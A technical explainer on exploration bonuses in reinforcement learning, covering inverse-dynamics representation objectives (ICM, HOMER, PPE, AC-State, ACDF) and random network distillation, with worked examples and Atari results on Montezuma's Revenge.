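In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call features sufficient if any two states with the same features also have the same value for every action under the optimal policy. They proved that maximising the information the features carry about the agent's action does not guarantee sufficiency. In their counterexample, the same action leads from two states to different places with different rewards, but an encoder can merge the two states and still allow perfect inference of the action. Training the features to predict the immediate reward as well does not help if both states give the same immediate reward. These failures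 occur even with data from every state and models of unlimited accuracy.

Rakelly and colleagues also proved that another objective, which they call forward information, does guarantee sufficient features for every reward function. It might seem that the forward loss in ICM should therefore solve the problem, but the two differ. Forward information is

H(z′) − H(z′ | z, a),

where z and z′ are the current and next features, a is the action and H measures uncertainty. The second term favours predictable features, as ICM's forward loss does. The first favours features that vary, which stops the encoder from gaining predictability by throwing information away. ICM has no counterpart to the first term. In the earlier example of a position and a random pixel, the pixel could just as well be a traffic light that changes at random, and the same calculation would remove it from the features.

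The theorem applies to agents that choose actions from the features. ICM's policy has its own encoder, which takes the whole image as input, so it can still learn to stop at a red light if doing so increases the extrinsic reward. But it gets no bonus for exploring what the lights do.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) separates uncontrollable information instead of discarding it. It uses an inverse loss to divide the features of a learned world model into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports better robustness than with the usual inverse loss.

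### Learning from real and fake transitions

Misra and colleagues' algorithm, HOMER, replaces the inverse loss with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from fake ones. Each fake combines the observation and action from one transition with the outcome of another. On the ring, the classifier has to separate cells 5 and 8, because moving right from cell 4 can lead to 5 but never to 8. HOMER then trains policies to reach each state it has identified and uses those policies to explore further.

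The paper proves that, with high probability, HOMER finds a small set of policies such that, for every state, one of them reaches it at least half as often as the best possible policy would. The number of episodes this takes is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, and does not depend on how many images each state can produce. The proof allows random transitions, but assumes that each image comes from only one state, that the agent can reach every state with reasonable probability, and that the networks are flexible enough to represent the right classifier and policies.

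This repair brings back the noise problem. Efroni and colleagues give the example of an agent walking past ducks on a pond. HOMER's classifier can use the ducks to recognise a fake transition, so the algorithm treats each combination of agent and duck positions as a separate state. With 100 places to stand and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, it has 100,000 states to learn.

Efroni and colleagues introduced the exogenous block Markov decision process to study such cases. Its hidden state has two parts, one that the agent's actions can change and one that changes by itself. The uncontrollable part, such as the ducks, may be random and take any number of values, but it never affects the controllable part.

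Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), trains a classifier to predict which sequence of actions led to an observation, not just which action came last. If the classifier cannot tell two sequences apart by their outcomes, PPE treats them as leading to the same controllable state and drops one of the sequences. The ducks don't help the classifier, because they behave the same way whichever fixed sequence the agent follows.

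With S controllable states, A actions and episodes of H steps, PPE needs a number of episodes proportional to S²A²H, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the amount of noise. The proof requires a nearly fixed starting state and nearly deterministic controllable dynamics. With 100 states and 20 steps, transition probabilities can differ from those of a deterministic model by at most 1 in 8,000. Sticky actions, which repeat the previous action with probability 0.25, far exceed this limit.

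Efroni and colleagues compared these approaches on a "combination lock", in which the agent must take the right action at every step to earn the full reward. PPE solved it at every length they tried, from 5 to 40 steps. HOMER and a variant that used a one-step inverse model failed even at 5 steps. In a separate test, adding noise made HOMER's features much worse at separating states, but made the inverse model's features only slightly worse. Even without noise, however, the inverse model had trouble separating the two states that lead to a reward.

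### Inferring an action from several steps later

Lamb and colleagues extended the inverse loss over several steps. Their method, AC-State, infers the first action of a sequence from the features at its start and the features k steps later, where k ranges from 1 to K. It also limits the number of codes the encoder can use, to discard unnecessary information.

On the ring, k = 2 is enough to separate cells 5 and 8. An agent that gets from cell 6 to cell 5 in exactly two steps must have started with left or stay, while one that gets to cell 8 must have started with right. If the two cells had the same features, the model could not tell these cases apart. Separating cells on opposite sides of the ring, 150 apart, requires k = 75.

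According to the theorem, the smallest encoder that minimises this loss recovers exactly the controllable part of the state, given unlimited data. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many controllable states, that their dynamics are deterministic, and that the agent can get from any one to any other within D steps. The agent must also try every action in every controllable state, and its choices must not depend on the noise. Unlike PPE, AC-State can learn from a single unbroken run, without restarting from a fixed state.

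In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) showed that looking D steps ahead is not always enough, as Lamb and colleagues had claimed it was. Lamb and colleagues' proof assumed that the agent can reach any two states from some third state in the same number of steps, and that this number is at most D. In one of Levine, Stone and Zhang's examples, with four states and D = 3, the number is 4. They proved that 2D² + D steps always suffice if any number does. For D = 10, that means looking up to 210 steps ahead instead of 10.

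In some environments no number of steps suffices. On a six-cell ring where the agent can only move left or right, every move takes it from an odd cell to an even one or back. The cells it can reach from a given cell in exactly k steps are therefore all odd or all even, so position modulo 3 is enough to infer the first action for any k.

As a remedy, Levine and colleagues proposed ACDF, which adds a forward model that predicts the next features. If two merged states respond differently to an action, the forward loss forces the encoder to separate them. States that respond alike can stay merged. On the six-cell ring, this loses only the difference between odd and even cells, which the agent cannot influence. They proved that with enough steps and unlimited data, every encoder that minimises the combined loss is correct, again assuming finite, deterministic controllable dynamics and noise that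 actions do not affect.

ICM also has a forward loss, but its inverse model uses only pairs of consecutive states. On the 300-cell ring, features that encode only the position modulo 3 make both losses zero.

### When a curious agent collects the data

AC-State assumes that the agent's choices do not depend on things it cannot control, which is a difficult assumption to meet with curiosity. Suppose an agent tends to turn left when a certain picture appears on a television it does not control. The picture then helps predict the action. A destination several steps away often leaves the first action uncertain, so the encoder can lower the inverse loss by including the picture.

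*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested this with policies that depended on the noise to different degrees, and found that AC-State could learn noise-free features only if the data collection was also free of noise. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) points out that multi-step inverse models in continuous control remain vulnerable to distractors that vary with things the agent controls. It breaks this link by choosing actions at random during data collection.

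Random actions satisfy the assumption but explore badly. In a maze where some actions sent the agent back to the start, Lamb and colleagues found that a random policy reached fewer than a quarter of the 68 states in 25,000 steps. AC-State reached all 68 by planning routes to states it had rarely visited. Each route began with one random action, and the inverse model learned only from those random actions. AC-State explores by counting visits to its learned states and uses no bonus for forward-model error.

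The proofs for PPE, AC-State and ACDF also assume a finite number of controllable states, so they don't apply to most robots. Ivashkov and colleagues use a one-step inverse model with continuous states and actions, and write that none of the multi-step results carries over to their setting. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) extends the inverse model in a continuous setting by having it reconstruct the whole action sequence from the first and last features, in order to retain unstable modes, which are directions in which small differences grow over time.

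The guarantees for all three methods do not cover the television in the maze. Their proofs require the controllable part of the state to change deterministically or nearly so. The channel belongs to that part because the agent's button affects it, but it responds to the button at random. HOMER's proof allows random transitions. HOMER would treat each channel as part of a state to reach, and because it does not reward prediction error, the television would not keep earning the agent a bonus. But a television with 1,000 channels could multiply the number of states by 1,000, and the bound on the number of episodes HOMER needs grows with the eighth power of the number of states.

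## How random network distillation works, 2018

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND) in October 2018. The method trains a network to reproduce the output of a fixed random function on the next observation. The network receives that observation as input, so it does not have to predict the future. RND therefore avoids the problem that a forward model has with the television in the maze, where neither the current observation nor the action determines the next picture.

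The fixed function is the target network f, a neural network whose random initial weights never change. It turns an observation x into a vector of k numbers. The predictor network f̂ also turns x into k numbers, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared distance

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

on the observations that the agent meets. "Distillation" is the usual name for training one network to copy another. When an action leads to a new state s′, the agent's bonus is

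i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The target network's output has no meaning, and the agent uses it only to measure prediction error. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs similar to those they have trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent has seen few observations like the current one.

In the random-features method, the forward model predicts the features of s′ from s and the action, whereas RND's predictor receives s′ itself.

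### Four causes of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- Too little data. The predictor has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- A stochastic target. The right answer varies even when the input is the same, as with the coin. This is aleatoric uncertainty.
- An inadequate model. The input lacks necessary information, or the network is too limited to represent the answer.
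- Imperfect optimisation. The network could represent the answer, but training fails to find the right weights.

The bonus should reflect only prediction errors caused by a lack of data. RND excludes errors due to randomness or an inadequate model by its choice of prediction target, which avoids the computation needed to measure learning progress. The target network is deterministic, so each observation has one correct output. The predictor receives the same input as the target, so it isn't missing any information. If the two networks have the same architecture, at least one setting of the predictor's weights reproduces the target exactly.

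A bonus based on an autoencoder meets only part of this description. The autoencoder has to reproduce its input image, so the right answer is again fixed, but the network may be too small to reproduce every image. When Burda and colleagues used its reconstruction error as the bonus and kept the rest of their method, the agent did better than one without a bonus and worse than one with RND.

Imperfect optimisation remains a source of prediction error in RND. The predictor learns by gradient descent from a stream of frames that changes as the agent explores, and it may still make noticeable errors on an intricate image after many visits. The agent then receives a bonus for that image as if it were new. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a blog post by two of the inventors, omits this cause from its list of sources of prediction error and describes RND as immune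 to the noisy-TV problem, which is too strong a claim for this and other reasons.

### Random targets and random inputs

RND's target is deterministic even when its inputs are random. In the coin example, the predictor receives the result of a flip and has to output f(heads) or f(tails), rather than predict the next flip. There are only two possible inputs, each with one correct output, so after enough flips the predictor learns both outputs and the coin no longer earns a bonus. The bonus disappears in the same way for a television that switches at random between two channels.

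Static is harder for the predictor to learn, because a screen of 42 by 42 pixels, each black or white, has 2 to the power of 1,764 possible patterns, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The predictor's error on static can fall only if what it learns from some frames carries over to others. This may well happen, since all static looks much alike, but the method doesn't guarantee it. A television with a large stock of distinct pictures can keep rewarding the agent for a long time, because the predictor has to learn each picture.

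In RND, the noise problem becomes one of too many different observations, which also affects count-based bonuses. Its severity depends on how quickly the prediction error falls for each observation and how much the predictor generalises.

### How fast the bonus fades

The rate is easy to calculate if the states have nothing in common. Represent each state by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that state's own position and 0 everywhere else. Let both networks be linear with a single output. The output for a state is then a single weight, w* in the target and w in the predictor, and no other state uses that weight. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves w a tenth of the way towards w* at each visit. The error becomes 0.9 times what it was and the squared error 0.81 times, so after n visits the bonus is

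i = 0.81ⁿ × (its starting value).

After 10 visits, about 12 percent is left. The table compares this decay with a count-based bonus of 1/√n.

| Visits | 0.81ⁿ | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.0000000007 | 0.10 |

*DORA The Explorer* (Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, 2018) used the same kind of decay to count visits. Each action in each state has a value that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 − α on every visit, where α is the learning rate. The base-(1 − α) logarithm of this value equals the number of visits. In the one-hot example, an agent could recover n from the RND bonus in the same way if it knew the bonus's starting value.

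However, RND uses the squared error itself, not its logarithm, and this changes which states the agent prefers. A state visited 110 times gets 95 percent of the bonus of one visited 100 times if the bonus decays as 1/√n, but 12 percent if it decays as 0.81ⁿ. The exponential also falls far faster than 1/n, and Kolter and Ng had shown that even 1/n falls too fast to guarantee sufficient exploration.

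The starting value also varies, because it depends on how far apart two random weights are. If the initial errors follow a normal distribution, about 8 percent of states start with less than 1 percent of the average bonus, and the agent would treat them as familiar. This is a good reason to give the target many outputs, because starting errors summed over many independent outputs vary much less between states.

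Real networks share weights across states, so training on one state can change the error on another. Suppose two frames with much the same content correspond to the overlapping vectors A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6). Both networks are still linear, and the predictor's two weights start with independent random errors d₁ and d₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared error on B is (0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂)², which averages 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Training on A alone corrects the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, so B's average error, and therefore its bonus, falls by 64 percent to 0.36 before the agent has seen B.

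Some generalisation of this kind is necessary, because otherwise every frame that differed by a pixel would count as new. But it makes the bonus for a state depend on visits to other states and on the details of training. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested RND in a world of 42 by 42 cells, which the agent saw as images. After 100,000 steps, they compared each state's bonus with 1/√n, where n was the true visit count. The RND bonus followed the general trend but varied widely between states with the same count, and for often-visited states it fell more steeply than 1/√n. The steeper fall agrees with the one-hot calculation, although the networks were far from linear.

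### Handwritten digits

Burda and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, to check whether the error tracks novelty. They trained a predictor to copy a random target on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The zeros stood for states an agent has visited many times, and the other digit for rarely visited ones. They varied the proportions while keeping the total number of images constant, then measured the predictor's error on new images of the rarer digit.

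The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. The test images were new, so the predictor had generalised from some images of a digit to others. An agent needs this ability to recognise a room from a slightly different position.

*How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* (2019), a blog post, gives a simpler demonstration in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The post trains the predictor on a machine-like pattern that repeats every 30 steps, then removes one part of the pattern. The pattern soon falls apart into shapes the predictor has not seen, and the bonus rises.

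### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

Making the target easy to represent creates the risk that a sufficiently powerful optimisation method could find a predictor that matches it on every input, including inputs the agent has never met. The target network itself is one such predictor. With such a predictor, the bonus would be zero everywhere, however little the agent had explored. In the example of A and B, once the linear predictor has learned both exactly, d₁ and d₂ are zero, and so is its error on every other pair of numbers.

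Burda and colleagues raised this objection themselves and replied that standard gradient-based training did not generalise that far in the MNIST experiment. The experiment supports their reply for images of digits and networks of that kind, but it doesn't establish how much generalisation to expect elsewhere. Later work has found cases of too much generalisation.

In the same blog post, the author first built both networks from filters covering 3 by 3 cells, and the agent showed almost no curiosity. A 3 by 3 patch of on-off cells has only 512 possible patterns, so a predictor that has learned the target's response to each of them can match the target even on an unfamiliar scene. Switching to dense layers, which combine information from the entire grid, fixed the problem.

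Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, trained RND on points lying on a ring. The error was low on the ring, as it should be, but also low in the middle, where there were no data. The errors in the two regions overlapped too much for the bonus to reliably distinguish the regions.

Their explanation, worked out for idealised, very wide networks, is that the error depends on the target and the predictor together. A predictor learns some patterns of variation quickly and extends them correctly to new inputs, but it learns others slowly. The error on a new input stays large only if the target varies in ways that the predictor learns slowly. When the two networks have the same architecture, the target's output probably varies mostly in ways that the predictor learns quickly. Using the same architecture ensures that the predictor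 can represent the target, but it also makes the predictor more likely to generalise too far.

Jeong and colleagues replaced the target with a set of random cosine waves with an adjustable typical frequency. Higher-frequency waves are harder to extend beyond the data, so unvisited inputs keep more of their bonus. But they also make the target more sensitive to noise, so two noisy views of the same place can have almost unrelated outputs. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not by itself solve the noisy-TV problem.

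### The training loop

Burda and colleagues combined RND with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that collects a batch of experience, improves the policy on it for a few passes, and then discards it. OpenAI wrote that small details of the implementation separated an agent that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge from one that could complete the first level. In order, the algorithm does the following:

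1. An agent takes random actions for a number of steps, only to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each pixel.
2. The current policy plays 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each. After every step, the algorithm computes the bonus from the new observation.
3. It divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the spread of their returns.
4. It computes the returns of the bonus and of the extrinsic reward separately, so that each can have its own discount factor, and combines them to judge which actions were better than expected.
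5. It updates the pixel statistics with the new batch.
6. It makes four passes over the batch, training the policy on all of it and the predictor on about a quarter.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat 30,000 times, which amounts to 1.97 billion frames of play.

Before a frame reaches the target or the predictor, the algorithm subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. Burda and colleagues call this whitening. Most networks can adapt to badly scaled inputs by changing their weights, but the target's weights are frozen. If the inputs vary too little for those weights, the target's output barely changes, and the predictor can match it by learning a constant. The 2019 blog post describes the same failure with a different cause. Initial weights close to zero made every output about 0.5, which the predictor learned at once.

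Whitening can drastically affect exploration. When Yuan and colleagues divided pixel values by 255 instead of whitening them, their RND agent scored zero in Super Mario Bros.

Clipping limits the effect of pixels that rarely change. Suppose a pixel is 0 except in one of every 10,000 frames, when an object appears there and raises it to 200. Its standard deviation is about 2, so whitening turns the 200 into about 100, while ordinary pixels stay within a few units of zero. A few such pixels could outweigh the rest of the image or saturate the target, pushing its units to the ends of their range, where they no longer respond to changes in the input. Clipping reduces the 100 to 5, which still makes the object stand out. The random steps at the start serve a similar purpose, since without them the first frames would be scaled by statistics from almost no data.

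Because the pixel statistics used for whitening keep changing, the same frame can reach the target in a slightly different form later in training, which changes the target's output. This drift should slow as the running averages cover more frames. A large change in the target's outputs would defeat the method. The blog post describes a bug that gave the target new random weights in every episode. The predictor had to start learning again each time, and the bonus stayed high in places the agent had visited often.

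The bonus itself also needs scaling. Its raw size depends on the networks and the game and shrinks as the predictor learns, so a weight that suits one game or one stage of training may be far too large or small for another. Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return. That return does not stop when a game ends, so no one can compute it exactly. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual substitute, a discounted sum that looks backwards over the bonuses already received:

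c ← γc + i.

Random network distillation scales its intrinsic reward by a running standard deviation, which is easy to track. Yuan and colleagues found that agents with almost any kind of intrinsic reward failed to explore without this sort of scaling.

The predictor trains on only part of the experience because the bonus is temporary. Burda and colleagues began with 32 copies of the game and expected more copies to help the policy find and exploit each bonus before it faded. But if the predictor also learned from the extra data, the bonus would fade sooner and cancel some of the advantage. They therefore kept each observation for the predictor with probability 0.25 for 128 copies and 0.03125 for 1,024, so that it trained on about 4,096 observations per batch, the same as with 32 copies.

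How often the extra networks are updated seems to matter less than the scaling. Yuan and colleagues varied this for several curiosity methods, from every time to 1 percent of the time, and found no setting that was best in general.

### Without actions, a forward model or a learned encoder

The intrinsic curiosity module trains an encoder, an inverse-dynamics model and a forward model. RND trains only the predictor and computes the bonus with one pass of each batch through the networks. It needs only numeric observations from the environment. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), for example, applies RND to a language model's internal activations, with a small predictor and a frozen random target for each of several layers.

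ICM's inverse loss could give different places the same features and end exploration of the 300-cell ring after four cells. RND has no inverse loss, so nothing trains its random target to give cells 5 and 8 the same output. RND can also reward an agent for seeing a traffic light change or another driver's car appear, which inverse-dynamics features are likely to omit.

But RND also has no filter for what the agent controls. In the example of a position and a random pixel, ICM's encoder learned to ignore the pixel. RND treats the same position with the pixel on and with the pixel off as two different observations. With ten such pixels, every position has 1,024 versions. If the predictor did not generalise at all, the agent would have to visit one position about 10,000 times to bring the bonus for all its versions down to 12 percent. Leaves moving in a breeze also produce new observations,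 and only the predictor's ability to generalise limits the resulting bonus.

RND also gives little bonus for surprising connections between familiar places. Suppose the agent finds a door between two rooms it has visited many times. ICM can give a bonus for going through the door, because its forward model has not been trained on this transition. RND gives almost none, because its bonus depends only on the observation after the action, and the second room is already familiar.

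To isolate the effect of what the network predicts, Burda and colleagues also built an agent whose predictor took the current observation and the action and predicted the random features of the next observation. They kept everything else the same, including the scaling and the policy algorithm. The RND agent did far better on Montezuma's Revenge.

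## Random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge, 2018

By the end of training, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent with the forward model averaged 400. The human average is 4,753. Before RND, no agent had beaten the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's memory. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agent in an anonymous paper, under review at the same time, also did this, by a smaller margin.

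Besides introducing the bonus, Burda and colleagues changed how the agent combines its rewards, how far ahead it looks and how many games it plays at once. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) calls these changes critical to RND's final performance.

### The standard run

The agents trained with PPO on 128 copies of the game, with a sticky-action probability of 0.25. A standard run lasted 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. Each game lasted at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes.

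The policy received the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, while the target and predictor networks received only the latest frame. The algorithm clipped every extrinsic reward to between −1 and 1, so picking up a key and opening a door counted equally in training, regardless of their point values in the game. The published scores are in unclipped game points.

### Two value heads

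PPO evaluates an action by comparing the return that followed it with the expected return. A value function, which is an output of the network, estimates the expected return from the current state. Burda and colleagues gave the network two such outputs, or value heads, one for the extrinsic return and one for the return from the bonus. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the total return splits into R = R_E + R_I, and the total value is V = V_E + V_I.

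Separate heads allow the two returns to follow different rules. In the standard run, the extrinsic return stops when a game ends and has a discount factor of 0.999. The bonus return is non-episodic, meaning it continues past the end of a game, and has a discount factor of 0.99. PPO gives the extrinsic part twice the weight of the bonus part when it combines them.

The bonus return continues past the end of a game because a room the agent has never seen will still be new in the next one. Burda and colleagues illustrate this with a player, Alice, who could attempt a difficult manoeuvre to reach a possible secret room. Suppose she succeeds one time in five and otherwise loses the game. Reaching the room is worth 10 units of future bonus, playing safe is worth 3, and starting again is worth 2.5. If the return stops at the end of the game, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she should play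 safe. If the return continues, the attempt is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so she should try it, because failing only means spending time in familiar rooms again.

The extrinsic return has to stop at the end of each game, or an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose all its lives on purpose and repeat this forever. If each round takes 100 steps and ends with a reward of 1, repeating it forever has a discounted value of about 9.5, compared with about 0.9 for collecting the reward once. OpenAI's team once removed this safeguard by accident, when a bug filled an array with zeros and made the extrinsic return continue into the next game. They found the bug after noticing that the extrinsic value estimate looked suspiciously periodic.

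When both returns stopped at the end of the game, a single head did slightly better than two. Burda and colleagues had expected two heads to help even when both returns followed the same rules, because each head would have its own training signal, and the extrinsic rewards follow a fixed rule while the bonus keeps changing. The remaining reason to use two heads is that they allow the two returns to follow different rules.

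### Runs on the bonus alone

To test the bonus alone, Burda and colleagues trained agents that never received the game's reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms. They found more when the bonus return continued past the end of the game, and still more when its discount factor was 0.999 instead of 0.99. One run with both settings found 21 rooms.

In four of the five runs with those settings, the best game scored 6,700 points. The best game by the pseudo-count agent, which did receive the game's reward, had scored 6,600, though that agent trained for only 100 million frames. A curious agent earns points because it needs keys to open doors and reach new rooms. Once picking up a key became routine, the bonus for it disappeared and the agent had no reason to repeat it, so the average score did not stay near the best one.

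Burda and colleagues also plotted the bonus over one game, the first in which an agent picked up a torch. Before reaching the torch, the agent passed through 17 rooms, collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet, and opened two doors. The bonus rose sharply at many recognisable events, such as losing a life, narrowly escaping an enemy, getting past an obstacle or picking up an object. It spiked strongly at the torch, which the agent had never touched before, and less at events that were rare but not new. This is only one game, but it suggests that the bonus responds to more than a change of room.

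When the agents also received the extrinsic reward, a non-episodic bonus still led them to more rooms than an episodic one, but the difference was smaller and average scores were about the same. Burda and colleagues think the extrinsic reward preserves useful behavior. The Super Mario agent of 2017 had no extrinsic reward and lost its skill when the bonus ran out.

### Looking further ahead

Raising the discount factor for the extrinsic reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74 percent of its value at 0.999, compared with about 5 percent at 0.99.

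Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 also gives the extrinsic reward more weight relative to the bonus, as Burda and colleagues pointed out in the version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2019. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 and to 1,000 with 0.999. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to vary the weights and the discount factor independently, which they did not do.

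Raising the discount factor for the bonus to 0.999 as well made the agent perform worse. This conflicts with the runs that used only the bonus, where the higher discount factor had helped the agent find more rooms. Burda and colleagues noted the conflict but did not explain it.

### Memory, and runs that disagree

With an extrinsic discount factor of 0.99, a recurrent policy, which carries a memory from step to step, did worse than one that sees only the last four frames. Burda and colleagues had expected the recurrent policy to do better because the screen does not show everything an agent needs to know. It shows how many keys the player holds, but not where they came from, how many the player has used or which doors are already open.

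With a discount factor of 0.999, the two versions of the paper differ on which policy does better. In the conference submission, the policy without memory consistently beats the recurrent one on Montezuma's Revenge, and its average in the main comparison is 11,347, against 8,152. In the public version, the recurrent policy is better at every number of parallel games. A footnote in that version reports that, for the policy without memory, the five runs used for the discount-factor results differed greatly from ten later runs of its best setting.

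Burda and colleagues suggested that a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, largely determine how a run turns out. The code had also changed between the two sets of runs. They asked others to compare against the later results, which they had reproduced with the released code.

The figure of 8,152 is an average of three runs, and chance can strongly affect an average of so few. If half of all runs settled at 6,000 points and half at 14,000, the true average would be 10,000, but the average of three runs would have a standard error of about 2,300, and the average of ten runs would have one of about 1,300. Other implementations have come fairly close to 8,152. A single run of CleanRL's *Random Network Distillation (RND)*, an open re-implementation, scored 7,100 after about 250 hours, and the agent that supplied training data for *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning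 Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reached around 7,000.

Papers still use both of the original figures. *Go-Explore* (2019) lists RND at 11,347, while *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists it at 8,152. A method reported to beat RND by 2,000 points may therefore have beaten only the lower figure.

### More games at once

Burda and colleagues also varied the number of parallel games from 32 to 1,024. They trained the predictor on the same number of observations per batch so that the bonus would fade at the same rate per update while the policy learned from larger batches. Agents trained on more games scored higher after a similar number of updates and reached higher final scores. The gains levelled off sooner for the policy without memory.

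With 1,024 games, recurrent agents averaged 10,070 points at the end of training, after about 16 billion frames. According to OpenAI, this is an average over nine runs, each of which found 20 to 22 rooms. The best run averaged 14,415 points.

The well-known score of 17,500 comes from the best game of a single run in a different experiment. In that experiment, the agents with 32 games trained for longer, up to 1.6 billion frames, and reached an average of 7,570. The run with the 17,500 game, one of ten, visited all 24 rooms over the course of its training and completed the first level once.

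The long runs with 32 games made 1.6 million updates to the networks, more than three times as many as the runs with 1,024 games, but used a tenth as many frames. Their lower average suggests that extra updates do not make up for less experience per update. This fits the researchers' expectation that more games would help the policy exploit each bonus before it faded.

### Scores on six games

The main comparison covered six Atari games with sparse rewards. The table gives average scores at the end of training for recurrent agents, from three runs each, next to the best earlier results and average human scores.

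| Game | RND | PPO alone | Forward-model bonus | Previous best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

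On Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored more than three times as much as PPO alone. Burda and colleagues note that other algorithms without a special exploration method also reliably reach about 2,500, so the comparison with PPO is a fair measure of what the bonus and its accompanying techniques add. The previous best score, 3,700, came from pseudo-counts, but that comparison is less fair because the RND agents trained for about 20 times as many frames.

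The human average is a low standard. The human world record is 1.2 million points, according to *First return, then explore* (2020).

The results on the other games were mixed. On Venture, PPO alone scored zero, and adding either bonus raised its score above the human average. RND beat the previous best by 46 points, but that margin is too small to mean much with three runs. On Private Eye, RND did far better than PPO but reached only about half the previous best, which also came from pseudo-counts. On Solaris, the three agents scored about the same, all far below the human average.

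PPO alone passed the human average on Gravitar, so an agent needs little help from the bonus in this game. Among the policies without memory in the conference submission, RND scored 2,217, slightly below PPO's 2,370 and the forward-model agent's 2,654. The record on Gravitar was therefore due more to the recurrent policy than to RND.

None of the agents found a positive reward in Pitfall!, which was the usual result at the time because the game's rewards are so sparse. An exploration bonus can keep an agent moving through new places, but if the agent never reaches a reward, it can learn only from the bonus.

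### Back and forth between two rooms

The forward-model agent scored 400 points, fewer than PPO scored with no bonus, so the bonus must have hurt performance. By the end of training, the agent had settled into moving back and forth between two rooms, which indicates how the bonus did harm.

Sticky actions made this worthwhile. Suppose the agent is walking right, is one step from the edge of a room and chooses to turn back. With probability 0.75, it turns back and sees the same room. With probability 0.25, the game repeats the step to the right and the next room appears. Let a and b be the random features of those two frames. The forward model's best prediction is 0.75a + 0.25b, and its average squared error is

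0.75 × 0.25 × ‖a − b‖² ≈ 0.19 ‖a − b‖².

More training does not reduce this error. The same uncertainty exists in the middle of a room, but the two possible frames there differ only in the position of a small figure, so a and b are close together. At the edge of a room, the whole screen changes. If the distance between a and b is ten times as large there, the permanent bonus is a hundred times as large. The edge between two rooms is therefore a case of the noisy TV problem, and the agent can trigger it by walking to the edge.

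The RND predictor takes the new frame itself as input, so once it has learned the target's output for both rooms, the agent gets almost no intrinsic reward for moving between them.

OpenAI's team had considered the noisy-TV problem a mainly theoretical concern for a game as deterministic as Montezuma's Revenge. The randomness came from the test rule, not the game. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

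This comparison is the paper's controlled evidence on noise, because the two agents differed only in their prediction task. The gap between 8,152 and 400 is also much too large to be explained by three unlucky runs. The explanation for the gap is less certain, because it comes from watching the trained agents. All of the paper's experiments used sticky actions, so none of them tests whether the forward-model agent would have stopped going back and forth without sticky actions.

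The noise also suited RND, because a crossing has two likely outcomes and the predictor soon learns both. A television with thousands of pictures would have been a harder test.

The experiment did not include the intrinsic curiosity module. The forward model predicted random features, which Burda and colleagues chose because they had performed about as well as other features in their earlier study of 54 environments. Inverse-dynamics features would probably not have removed the problem. The agent moves between rooms through its own actions, so a change of room is informative about those actions, and training would encourage the encoder to retain it.

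### Playing with skulls

Once the RND agent had collected all the extrinsic rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in and out between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar.

Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations are rare in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach and survive. For example, if the agent usually dies trying to jump over the skull, the predictor trains on few frames that show the agent in the air just above it, and its error on those frames falls slowly. The bonus for standing on a safe ledge disappears much sooner.

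The non-episodic return may add to the skull's attraction, because losing the last life only sends the agent back to the start. The same willingness to take risks helps Alice look for a secret room, but there may be nothing to find behind the skull.

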